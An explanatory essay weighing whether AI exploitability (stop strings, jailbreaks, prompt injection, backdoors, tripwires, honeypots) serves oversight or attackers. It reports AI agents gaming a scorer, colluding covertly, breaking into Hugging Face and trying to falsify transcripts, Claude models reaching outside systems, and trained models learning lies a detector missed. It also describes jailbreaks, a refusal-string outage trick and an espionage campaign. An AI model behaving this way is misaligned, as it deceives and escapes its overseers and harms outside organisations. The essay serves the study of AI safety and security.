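# Is Human Exploitability of an AI System a Safety Feature or a Liability?

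## What it means for an AI system to be exploitable

An AI system is exploitable if a person can reliably get it to do something it would not otherwise do, by using a flaw in it or a response that its developers built in. The person might halt the system, extract information it holds, redirect it or switch off its safeguards. Computer security specialists treat such weaknesses as defects to find and fix before somebody misuses them. Some people who worry about AI systems turning against their developers argue that at least a few of these weaknesses could be useful, because a dependable one would give the humans in charge some leverage over a system that resisted correction. Critics reply that criminals, hostile states, disloyal employees and other AI systems would have the same leverage. Others would rather train AI systems for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown,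 so that nobody needs the weakness.

Much of the dispute is about who uses the weakness. An overseer is a person or body with legitimate authority to inspect, correct or stop the system. An attacker is anyone, human or AI, who uses a weakness without that authority. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates AI safety, which deals with unintended harm, from AI security, which deals with deliberate attacks. It defines a vulnerability as an "exploitable weakness" that an adversary can use. This is the usual definition, and a sensible one for people who defend computers, but it excludes an overseer who uses the same weakness to prevent a safety failure. Whether such overseers should exist is the point in dispute.

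### A stop signal that anyone could use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unintentionally created a small real example of exploitability. When its filters detect a policy violation while Claude is answering, they cut the answer off and return a refusal code with no explanatory message. Developers who build products on Claude need to check that their software handles this, so *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's public documentation, gave them a test string, a long line of characters that triggered a refusal on demand. Because Claude also reads web pages, documents and the output of other programs, anyone who saw the page could put the string where Claude would read it.

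In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the refusal string to every page of a blog out of irritation with machine-written spam. Claude then broke off conversations in which it read those pages, but only if the string was formatted as code. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent ran on Claude and regularly fetched its own Wikipedia talk page. A stranger pasted the string there, with a remark about testing the "claude killswitch", and every run that fetched the page stopped. Finding the cause took twelve hours because the sessions ended without an error message and looked like any other silent failure.

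In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette describes how an attacker could use a string that makes Claude refuse. After a refusal, developers had to delete the part of the conversation that triggered it before continuing. A product that stored and replayed the conversation would keep refusing until someone removed that part, so one insertion could cause a lasting outage. A customer monitored by a Claude-based compliance checker could also insert the string into their own session to escape the check.

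Frichette attributes the risk to products that feed Claude untrusted text rather than to a vulnerability in Claude itself, which is a fair engineering distinction. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models together with the components around them, so the system was exploitable under that definition, whoever was to blame.

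Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. While the string worked, anyone could probably have halted a Claude agent with one line of text, whether to stop a runaway agent or to sabotage a well-behaved one, though nobody had designed the string as an emergency brake.

### Jailbreaks, injections, backdoors and tripwires

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, someone might write a forbidden request in a language that rarely appeared in the safety training. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, this can work because the model is able to understand and answer the request, but its safety training didn't cover it. Other jailbreaks make two trained habits conflict, for instance by asking the model to play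 a character who never refuses.

Adversarial robustness is the ability to behave as intended while someone is searching for inputs that cause failure, and current models have only some of it. Bengio and colleagues report that many leading models now resist most of the well-known jailbreaks, but that attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers stay a step behind attackers because they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

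In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, when an assistant compares hotels for a customer, one hotel's web page might contain text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI assistants to recommend that hotel. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the research literature on attacks, distinguishes jailbreaks, which come from the user, from injections, which come from outside data. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call the hotel case "indirect", but the narrower sense is useful because it separates cases where the user is the attacker from cases where the user is the victim. The underlying flaw is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing in that channel reliably marks which is which.

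A backdoor is an input, called the trigger, together with the behaviour that training has attached to it. It is usually hidden from ordinary users. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example in Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers trained it to switch from English to French when a short Latin phrase appears. Vassilev and colleagues describe a harmful one, in which a planted word acts as a jailbreak for any request. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would set it off and grow suspicious. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) tests triggers for beneficial purposes such as access control and safety enforcement, so a backdoor need not be an attack. Whether such a trigger stays secret and survives further training has to be tested by experiment.

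A tripwire is a test or monitored temptation meant to expose an AI system's bad behaviour or shut the system down when it misbehaves. For example, an overseer might leave out a file of false passwords that no honest task requires, with software that halts an agent if it opens the file. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes tripwires that watch a running system for signs of trouble, such as self-modification, and recommends keeping their workings where the system cannot read them. The AI's own conduct sets off a tripwire, unlike a trigger, which comes from somebody else's input. The distinction can blur in practice, because an outsider could halt the agent by using prompt injection to make it open the password file.

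### Sorting the weaknesses

People discover some weaknesses in AI systems, including most jailbreaks, and deliberately plant others, such as the Latin phrase. Whoever plants a weakness knows it exists and can test it, document it and perhaps remove it. When a weakness is discovered instead, the overseers may be the last to hear of it, and they may not know how to remove it once they do.

Weaknesses also differ in who can exploit them. Anyone who can get text in front of the model can exploit some of them. Others require a key, which can be a secret, a credential or physical access, and whoever has it is the key holder. A secret phrase is a poor key because using it reveals it to anyone watching. Anthropic's test string was long and apparently random, like a strong password, but it wasn't secret because Anthropic had published it in a manual.

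Weaknesses also differ in what they let an attacker do. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by four goals, which correspond fairly well to stopping a system, making it reveal something, steering it and removing its safeguards. An attacker can stop a chatbot from doing part of its job by planting text that says it may not use its search tool. As an example of making a system reveal something, they cite work in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the hidden developer instructions in some combinations of model and data. The hotel page is an example of steering, and a jailbreak removes safeguards.

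| Weakness | Found or planted | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in a rare language | Found | Anyone who can type to the model | Removes safeguards |
| Hidden instruction on a web page | Found | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Steers; can also stop or reveal |
| Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B | Planted | Anyone who knows the phrase | Steers |
| Anthropic's test string, before the patch | Planted | Anyone who had seen it | Stops |
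| Authenticated off switch | Planted | The key holder | Stops |

The jailbreak and the authenticated off switch differ in every column. Authentication means checking that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Lin and colleagues' textbook illustration shows what this check adds. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, a short number that a public formula produces from *m*. Bob can run the same formula to see whether noise on the line has damaged the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. Alice therefore uses a message authentication code, which depends on both *m* and a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve knows the formula but not *k*, so she cannot produce a valid code for her altered message.

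An off switch built on this principle ignores any stop order that lacks a valid code. The order also needs a date or a counter, or Eve could record a genuine one and resend it later. The check belongs in ordinary software outside the model, because a model that reads the code as text might accept a false one from a persuasive stranger.

Such a switch fits the definition of a weakness because it is a built-in response that lets a person reliably make the system do what it would not otherwise do. A thief with the key can use it as well as its owner can. The advantage is that overseers have one secret to guard, whereas a jailbreak has no such secret and any number of people may discover it independently.

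### When a weakness is worth keeping

Whether to keep a given weakness comes down to a comparison of expected harms. Keeping it makes sense if

p·e·H > q·L + C

On the left, *p* is the chance that the AI acts against its overseers over some period, *e* is the chance that the weakness then works, and *H* is the harm averted if it does. On the right, *q* is the chance that an attacker uses the weakness in the same period, *L* is the harm that follows, and *C* is the routine harm from false alarms and lost service. *H*, *L* and *C* must be in the same units. Each product weights a harm by its probability, in line with the definition of risk that Bengio and colleagues use.

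In an invented example, *p* is 1%, *e* is 50%, *H* is 1,000 units of harm, *q* is 10%, *L* is 20 and *C* is 1. The left side is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 and the right side is 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3, so the weakness is worth keeping. If it worked only one time in ten when it mattered, *e* would be 10%, the left side would fall to 1, and the weakness should be removed. With the other values unchanged, the weakness is worth keeping only if *e* is above 30%. If *e* stays at 50%, it is worth keeping only if *q* is below 20%.

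None of these numbers has been measured, and nobody has a good way to estimate *p*. The inequality is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who thinks an AI revolt is very unlikely has a low *p*, while someone who thinks a revolt is likely but expects the AI to have found and fixed the weakness beforehand has a low *e*. Both will want the weakness removed, but different evidence would change their minds.

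*e* is the chance that the weakness works on a system that is acting against its overseers and may be trying to avoid being stopped. It is easy to overestimate, because a 99% success rate on a cooperative model in a laboratory is only weak evidence of how well the weakness would work on such a system. *H* and *L* should count only the difference that the weakness makes, so *H* is smaller if overseers could cut the power anyway, and *L* is smaller if attackers have other ways in. Changing one term can also change another. Publishing a stop signal gives it to more people who might need it, but also to more attackers, which raises *q*. Requiring a key is meant to keep *q* low without lowering *e*, but *e* drops if an overseer can't find the key in an emergency.

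*C* depends largely on selectivity, which is how well a stop signal halts harmful activity without interrupting harmless activity. A high *C* can also lower the left side. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false positives, and a disabled tripwire has an *e* of zero.

*L* depends most on what the weakness does. A weakness that can only stop a system usually has a smaller *L* than one that removes its safeguards, because the user of a halted assistant loses some work, while an assistant without safeguards may help with a crime. If *L* rises from 20 to 200 in the invented example and nothing else changes, the right side becomes 21, while the left side is 5.

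"Usually" matters in that sentence because sometimes the AI is itself the security tool. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) concerns spyware with a header apparently meant to make AI scanners refuse to continue before they reach the malicious code. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports a fake request for nuclear weapon help inside a malicious script, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) covers a similar trick that uses a comment in the code. In these cases, attackers used a safeguard, the model's trained refusal, to try to stop the scan. The resulting harm depends on what other defences are in place. Schneier on Security notes that older detection methods, which match known patterns or observe a program's behaviour, still work. A firm that lets a model decide alone which files are safe therefore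 faces a much larger *L* than one that also runs its older scanners.

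## The case for leaving overseers a weakness they can use

The case for keeping a weakness starts from the fear that an AI system might acquire aims its developers never intended and hide them. Most methods of controlling an AI depend on its cooperation at some point. Developers question a model and take its answers as a guide to what it knows, or they test it and assume that it will behave the same way afterward. A deceptive system could defeat both methods, and the better it was at deceiving, the less warning developers would have. A jailbreak is different because it gets a model to answer against its training. Proponents hope that some weakness of this sort would still work after the AI had stopped cooperating.

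### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI then let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, work on site for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

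The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in. Many of the agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used, and about 1,200 ended up on a shared message board.

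Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. They looked for clues on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs of the test, and about 700 agents joined the attack. A large share of the runs ended at the start of July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13.

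The attack was alarming partly because the agents' goal was so minor. They attacked an outside company to get a passing mark. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Overseers would rely on the agents' transcripts to find out what had happened, but at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in falsifying them, and about 7% managed it in small trials.

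OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". A reader on the discussion site LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wrote that people had predicted this sort of conduct long ago and that seeing it happen was terrifying.

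It was still far from a revolt. The agents were trying to fool scoring software, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases the investigators found, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community largely treats such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and they look for a middle position between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

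The investigation also gives some support to the view that overseers should have an advantage over the AI. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, even while they planned to falsify the record of their actions, and they seemed not to expect the scorer to read that reasoning. The investigators learned a great deal from this blind spot, though it is not quite a weakness in the sense used here, because nobody had to exploit a flaw to make the agents write about their cheating.

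### A weapon against the AI

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, argues that AI systems are exploitable by default and that this endangers most plans for making AI safe. When the essay appeared on a discussion forum, a reader replied that this exploitability could be useful, because people could use adversarial examples as a weapon against AI systems. Adversarial examples are inputs constructed to make a model go wrong, such as a photograph with faint added noise that makes a classifier misidentify its contents. The reader pointed out that if researchers found a general defence, the AIs could use it to protect themselves.

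The reader's most practical suggestion was to use jailbreaks to extract secrets that people can verify. Suppose an AI has broken into a company's server and is hiding the fact. If its job also requires it to talk to people, they can try to jailbreak it into admitting the break-in. A jailbroken model may say all sorts of false things, so an admission alone is weak evidence, but somebody can check this one by inspecting the server. An administrator loses only an hour or so to each false confession, and one true confession is enough to expose the deception.

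With present-day models, the overseer can also retry a failed attempt by restoring the conversation to an earlier point and asking something else. The model will remember nothing of the first attempt, and it has to keep its secret through every new one.

However, the record of what an agent has done is usually in its transcript or notes rather than in the trained model, so a fresh copy of the model would have nothing to reveal about it. The overseer has to question the agent that did it, or a copy loaded with that agent's records. A fresh copy could at most show what the model is inclined to do, which the overseer can't check by inspecting a server.

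The commenter also had a more ambitious idea, that developers would ideally train an AI to resist most attacks but leave it weak in a few edge cases, preferably secret ones. This is a stronger proposal than keeping ordinary jailbreaks, which help criminals as well as overseers. In the earlier inequality, secrecy is supposed to keep *q* (the chance that an attacker uses the weakness) low while *e* (the chance that it works when overseers need it) stays high. *Backdoors might be good for AI safety*, a personal blog post, describes a concrete version in which developers would train a model to run code that ends its own program when it reads a rare string of text.

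The reader who proposed all this guessed that, on balance, the benefits of solving adversarial robustness outweighed the drawbacks. The reader noted that the most important uses for such exploits would come once AIs had begun retraining themselves without permission, but an AI that can retrain itself may be able to remove the weakness.

Gleave agreed that a weakness could be useful, but only in the main system, which acts in the world, and not in the helper systems that people use to train and check it. For example, a main system might write software while a helper inspects it for dangerous code. An overseer might jailbreak a weak main system into revealing a flaw that it had hidden. But if the helper is weak, the main system might write dangerous code that tricks the helper into approving it, and the overseer would wrongly believe the code was safe.

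That is a good distinction, but it is hard to maintain when one model does both jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they used the same model for much of their analysis. When reviewing the misleading code change, one analysis agent failed to say plainly that the conduct was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that either agent did so deliberately. Still, if developers kept a weakness in such a model so that they could question it, the model would have the same weakness when they used it as an inspector.

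Gleave accepted that attackers might also exploit a weak main system, but thought this could be tolerable in some settings. For example, people might use a system with no outside network connection to help build a more robust and better aligned successor. Few attackers could reach the isolated system, so *q* would be small.

Gleave also doubted that the advantage would last. If robustness is achievable in practice, advanced AI systems will probably improve themselves until they have it. People would then have only a short period in which an AI was dangerous enough to need testing with adversarial examples but not yet able to resist them. Gleave still thought the method could give early warning during that period.

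### Tripwires and honeypots

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a more systematic way to get an early warning, the tripwire. Tripwires may run without the system's knowledge, and one that offers bait is called a honeypot. In one example, the developers give an AI an apparent internet connection that is actually wired to a shutdown switch.

To build a honeypot, overseers first choose something that a system with hidden aims would want and an honest system would have no reason to touch. They can use a supposed internet connection if they fear the AI will try to escape, or an apparently unguarded file of its own test scores if they fear it will cheat.

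The overseers then watch whether the system takes the bait. They need a record that the system cannot edit, because it might try to falsify the record, just as the Hugging Face agents showed interest in falsifying transcripts. Bostrom also considered tripwires that need no bait and would detect a sudden jump in the system's abilities or suspicious patterns in its internal workings.

How much the result shows depends on how often deceptive and honest systems would each take the bait. Suppose the overseers start with a 10% suspicion that a system is deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive system would take the bait half the time, and an honest one would blunder into it 1% of the time. These figures are invented. If the system takes the bait, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the chance that it is deceptive at

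(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

If it leaves the bait alone, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 5%

Both results are informative. But suppose a deceptive system usually recognises the bait and takes it only 5% of the time. A positive result then raises the suspicion from 10% to about 36%, while a negative result lowers it only to 9.6%. Repeating the test adds little if a system that recognises one honeypot also recognises the others.

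In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak, because that is the best way to gain trust, and acts on its real aims only once nobody can stop it. It would pass every test until then. Passing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and weakest for the most capable systems, though failing can be strong evidence of danger.

Honeypots depend on an exploitable weakness, because they work only if the AI cannot reliably tell a test from real life. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

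The same weakness can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. An AI that cannot distinguish a simulation from reality is easier for overseers to bait, but it may also be easier for a criminal to convince that a real company is part of a game.

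Those cases also show how hard monitoring can be. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, so a fourth incident, from January 2026, went undiscovered until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad.

ExploitGym was a honeypot by accident. No agent could pass its impossible tasks honestly, and a great many tried to cheat. OpenAI did not realise that the agents had gone on to attack another company.

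Not everyone agrees on what such a result means. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat, and one wanted developers to stop using ExploitGym. On that view, the test partly created the behaviour it revealed. This is a fair reason not to treat the incident as typical of how the agents behave, and it applies to any honeypot, because honeypots are designed to tempt. However, agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work, and overseers need to know how the agents will respond.

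### Warning or weapon

Overseers can use a weakness to discover that an AI is deceiving them, or to stop an AI they already know is hostile. The case for the first use is much stronger, partly because detection has to succeed only once. Suppose 700 agents are misbehaving and a weakness works or fails on each independently. A jailbreak that drew a true confession from 1% of agents would produce at least one confession with probability 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. A stop signal that worked on 99% of agents would halt all 700 with probability 0.99⁷⁰⁰, which is less than one in a thousand, and on average seven agents would carry on.

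Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so neither figure would be as extreme in practice. Halting 693 agents out of 700 would also be well worth doing, provided that the other seven could not restart them. But the weapon clearly has to meet a harder requirement. *Backdoors might be good for AI safety* acknowledges that by the time an AI is trying to preserve itself, it may have spread copies across many computers, and a shutdown trigger would have to reach every one. The post also concedes that retraining can remove the trigger.

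A weakness is also more likely to work as a warning than as a weapon because overseers can use the warning earlier. They can look for signs of deception while the AI still makes mistakes and has little reason to expect a particular trick, but they need a weapon later, when the AI is more capable and has more reason to resist. They can also test a warning method beforehand on models deliberately trained to keep a secret, whereas it is much harder to rehearse a fight with a system more capable than any that exists.

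A weakness is also useless to overseers who don't know they need it. Even with a perfect stop signal, OpenAI would have had no reason to send it in July 2026 while it was unaware of the attack. Once somebody noticed, an ordinary security measure was enough, because Hugging Face could block the agents' access. That lowers *H* for a stop signal.

Hundreds of agents were reading the message board and acting on what they found there, so an overseer who knew about it might have steered them away from the attack by posting a message. But anyone who could post could exploit the agents' readiness to take direction from text, and one of the agents did so before any overseer. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

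Developers may be able to use a weakness as a warning without leaving it in the public product. They could release a hardened model and keep a less robust copy in the laboratory for questioning. Attackers would then have much less to exploit, but the copy's answers would be only indirect evidence about the released version, since the hardening might have changed more than the developer intended.

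A warning helps only if people respond to it sensibly. If developers simply train a model to leave each piece of bait alone, the model may get better at recognising bait without becoming any safer. The tests that companies publish have a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests only because training has taught it to game them.

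### How likely is the AI to turn?

The value of any weakness to overseers also depends on *p*, the chance that the AI acts against them. For minor misconduct, *p* is already high, as the Hugging Face agents showed, but *H* is fairly small. For a catastrophe, *H* is enormous and *p* is much harder to estimate. It makes sense to work out *p·e·H* separately for different kinds of misconduct, because a tripwire that is good at catching an agent that cheats on a test may give overseers no information about one that is waiting for a chance to seize power.

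In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers from METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

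The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the report. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did have it, Anthropic thought its defences were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

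These are judgements rather than measurements. Cotra writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that stronger AI systems will turn against human control. METR's conclusion also concerns the chance of a catastrophe, which requires a model that is both hostile and capable, so a hostile model too weak to do much damage would not change it. The review therefore supports a low *p* for catastrophic acts in mid-2026, but it is much less reassuring about what the models would do if they were more capable.

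If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it should rise as they become more capable, unless alignment or safeguards also improve. Capabilities may improve quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

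This weakens the case for keeping a weakness as a weapon, because present models probably cannot cause the catastrophe that would justify one, and later models that could may have learned to resist it. It strengthens the case for using a weakness as a warning. A model not yet capable enough to hide its aims well is also the most likely to take the bait, so overseers gain more from setting tripwires now than from waiting until *p* is high.

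## The case that any weakness is a liability

Someone can accept that tripwires give useful warnings and still want developers to fix every flaw they find, because anyone who discovers an ordinary flaw can exploit it. Cryptographers have long made the same argument against back doors in encryption. A further worry with AI is that another AI may discover the flaw.

### When one AI trains another

A model in training writes far too many answers for people to grade them all, so developers use other models to do much of the grading. Gleave's main argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* is that if a grading model has exploitable flaws, the model being trained will learn to exploit them. This can happen even if the model being trained doesn't want to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that fool the grader.

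Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a version of this in which one of the helpers was a lie detector. They used about 65,000 invented situations in which somebody asks an AI about facts it has been given. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each situation came with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The training went as follows:

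1. Experts mark 5% of the examples as truthful or deceptive, and the researchers train a lie detector on those labels. The detector reads the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an answer.
2. Cheaper labellers choose between the two answers in each remaining example. They prefer lies that they don't recognise, so the detector flags suspicious answers for an expert to check.
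3. The researchers train a second helper, a reward model, to predict how well the labellers will like an answer. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1.
4. The main model writes several answers to each question and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, and this step repeats.

A fixed formula stood in for the human labellers. The main model was usually Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small one.

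Suppose the detector catches a share *d* of all lies. A model that lied at random would earn an average of 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* points per lie, which beats the 1 point for the truth only if *d* is below a third. But in the experiment, the trained model lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, because training had led it to the particular lies that the detector missed.

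A better detector greatly reduced lying. Lies made up 93% of the trained model's answers in a run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, but only 8% in a run with a detector that caught 95%.

The researchers also found two other ways to keep the model honest. The first was a penalty for drifting away from an earlier, honest version of the model. The quantity that training maximises is then

*J* = *R* − β*D*

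where *R* is the reward, *D* measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a higher β pushed the rate of deception toward zero. With a very low β, the model began every answer with the same stock phrase about "initial reports", which looks much more like a trick for beating a scorer than an attempt to answer the question.

The second was to use an algorithm that learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't learn by trial and error which of its own lies score well. With detectors of realistic accuracy, the model lied less than 25% of the time.

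So a flawed helper can still train an honest model if it catches most lies or if the main model has little freedom to search for the gaps. This is a weaker conclusion than the 2023 essay suggested. But Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong drift penalty is practical for the largest models, whose developers have been reducing it, and they expect more capable learners to find a detector's gaps from fewer examples.

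People can also correct the helper during training if they notice the trick in time. Gleave suggests that developers then return the main model to an earlier checkpoint, which would remove what it had learned from the trick, and retrain it with the corrected helper.

A helper that only inspects the finished model is safer, since its results don't feed into training. Gleave rates the risk that a main model exploits such a tool as low to medium, compared with high for a reward model. However, a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model because it failed one check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose a check catches a dangerous model nine times in ten, and each round of retraining changes the model without making it safer. If the checks are independent, the chance that a dangerous model gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

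A flaw in the main system can also matter, even when the helper is a different model, because attacks on one system often work on others. Gleave's group trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo and, with no further training, about 3% against two other Go programs, which human professionals beat even less often. A weakness that overseers kept in the main system might therefore also exist in a separate helper.

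### Criminals and spies

The second objection concerns human attackers. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from Gleave's group, FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The researchers tested whether attackers with little skill could get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's official service, none of which required expertise in machine learning. The success rate was between 98% and 100% in every domain.

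One of the three was an old jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media. It worked on the new model without any changes, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

A weakness like this is expected to cause much more harm than it prevents. The jailbreak is public, so *q*, the chance that an attacker uses it, is close to 1. Overseers gain little, because anyone with the weights can study or alter a copy of the model without a jailbreak. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

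Those results came from tests, which injured nobody. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a case of real harm. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. The group had about 30 targets and broke into a handful.

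The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They divided the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked innocent by itself. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and an operator spent 5–20 minutes reviewing the results.

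Claude also hampered the operation by exaggerating and sometimes inventing findings, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and banned the accounts over the following ten days. It could do so because the spies were using Claude through Anthropic's own service. If they had used a downloaded model, no company could have watched them or cut them off.

The spies took advantage of the model's difficulty in telling tests from real life, which honeypots also depend on, but they also took advantage of poor authentication. A human security consultant would expect to see the client's written permission before breaking in, and an AI company can demand proof of that permission before it lets an account use a model for such work. This check would have made the spies' story harder to use without making the model better at spotting honeypots.

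Attackers have since turned to the AI industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking platforms. The criminal obtained credentials from an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an enclosed space for testing AI systems, by planting instructions in it. The credentials included keys that gave paid access to several companies' models. The criminal used the stolen keys in further attacks and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

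The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. But a person did exploit a system for evaluating AI, the kind of tool that overseers depend on, in much the way Gleave feared a main model would.

Some misuse does not depend on flaws in a model. One hacktivist in the same report used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month, and a perfectly robust model would not have protected those keys. Such harm does not count toward *L*, the harm that a weakness adds. The report also found only one case of misuse involving Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. It was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their output. The near absence of misuse may reflect better safeguards, narrower access or both.

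### Containing a fragile model

A fragile model is less dangerous inside a well-designed system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most organisations should work on the system around the model, because making the model robust is expensive and usually reduces its accuracy.

Their argument rests on a simple calculation about models that sort inputs into categories, such as fraud detectors. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *f* the share of inputs that come from attackers, and *z* the accuracy that the company would give up for robustness. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, robustness is worthwhile only if

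*z* < *f*·*A*

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs come from attackers, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate. It would have to be at least 94.05% accurate, even before the company counts the cost of training it.

The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as a mistake and everything else stays the same, Raff and colleagues' equation justifies giving up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy. They acknowledge that such a difference can make robustness worthwhile. A successful attack on a model that might help somebody build a weapon could do far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

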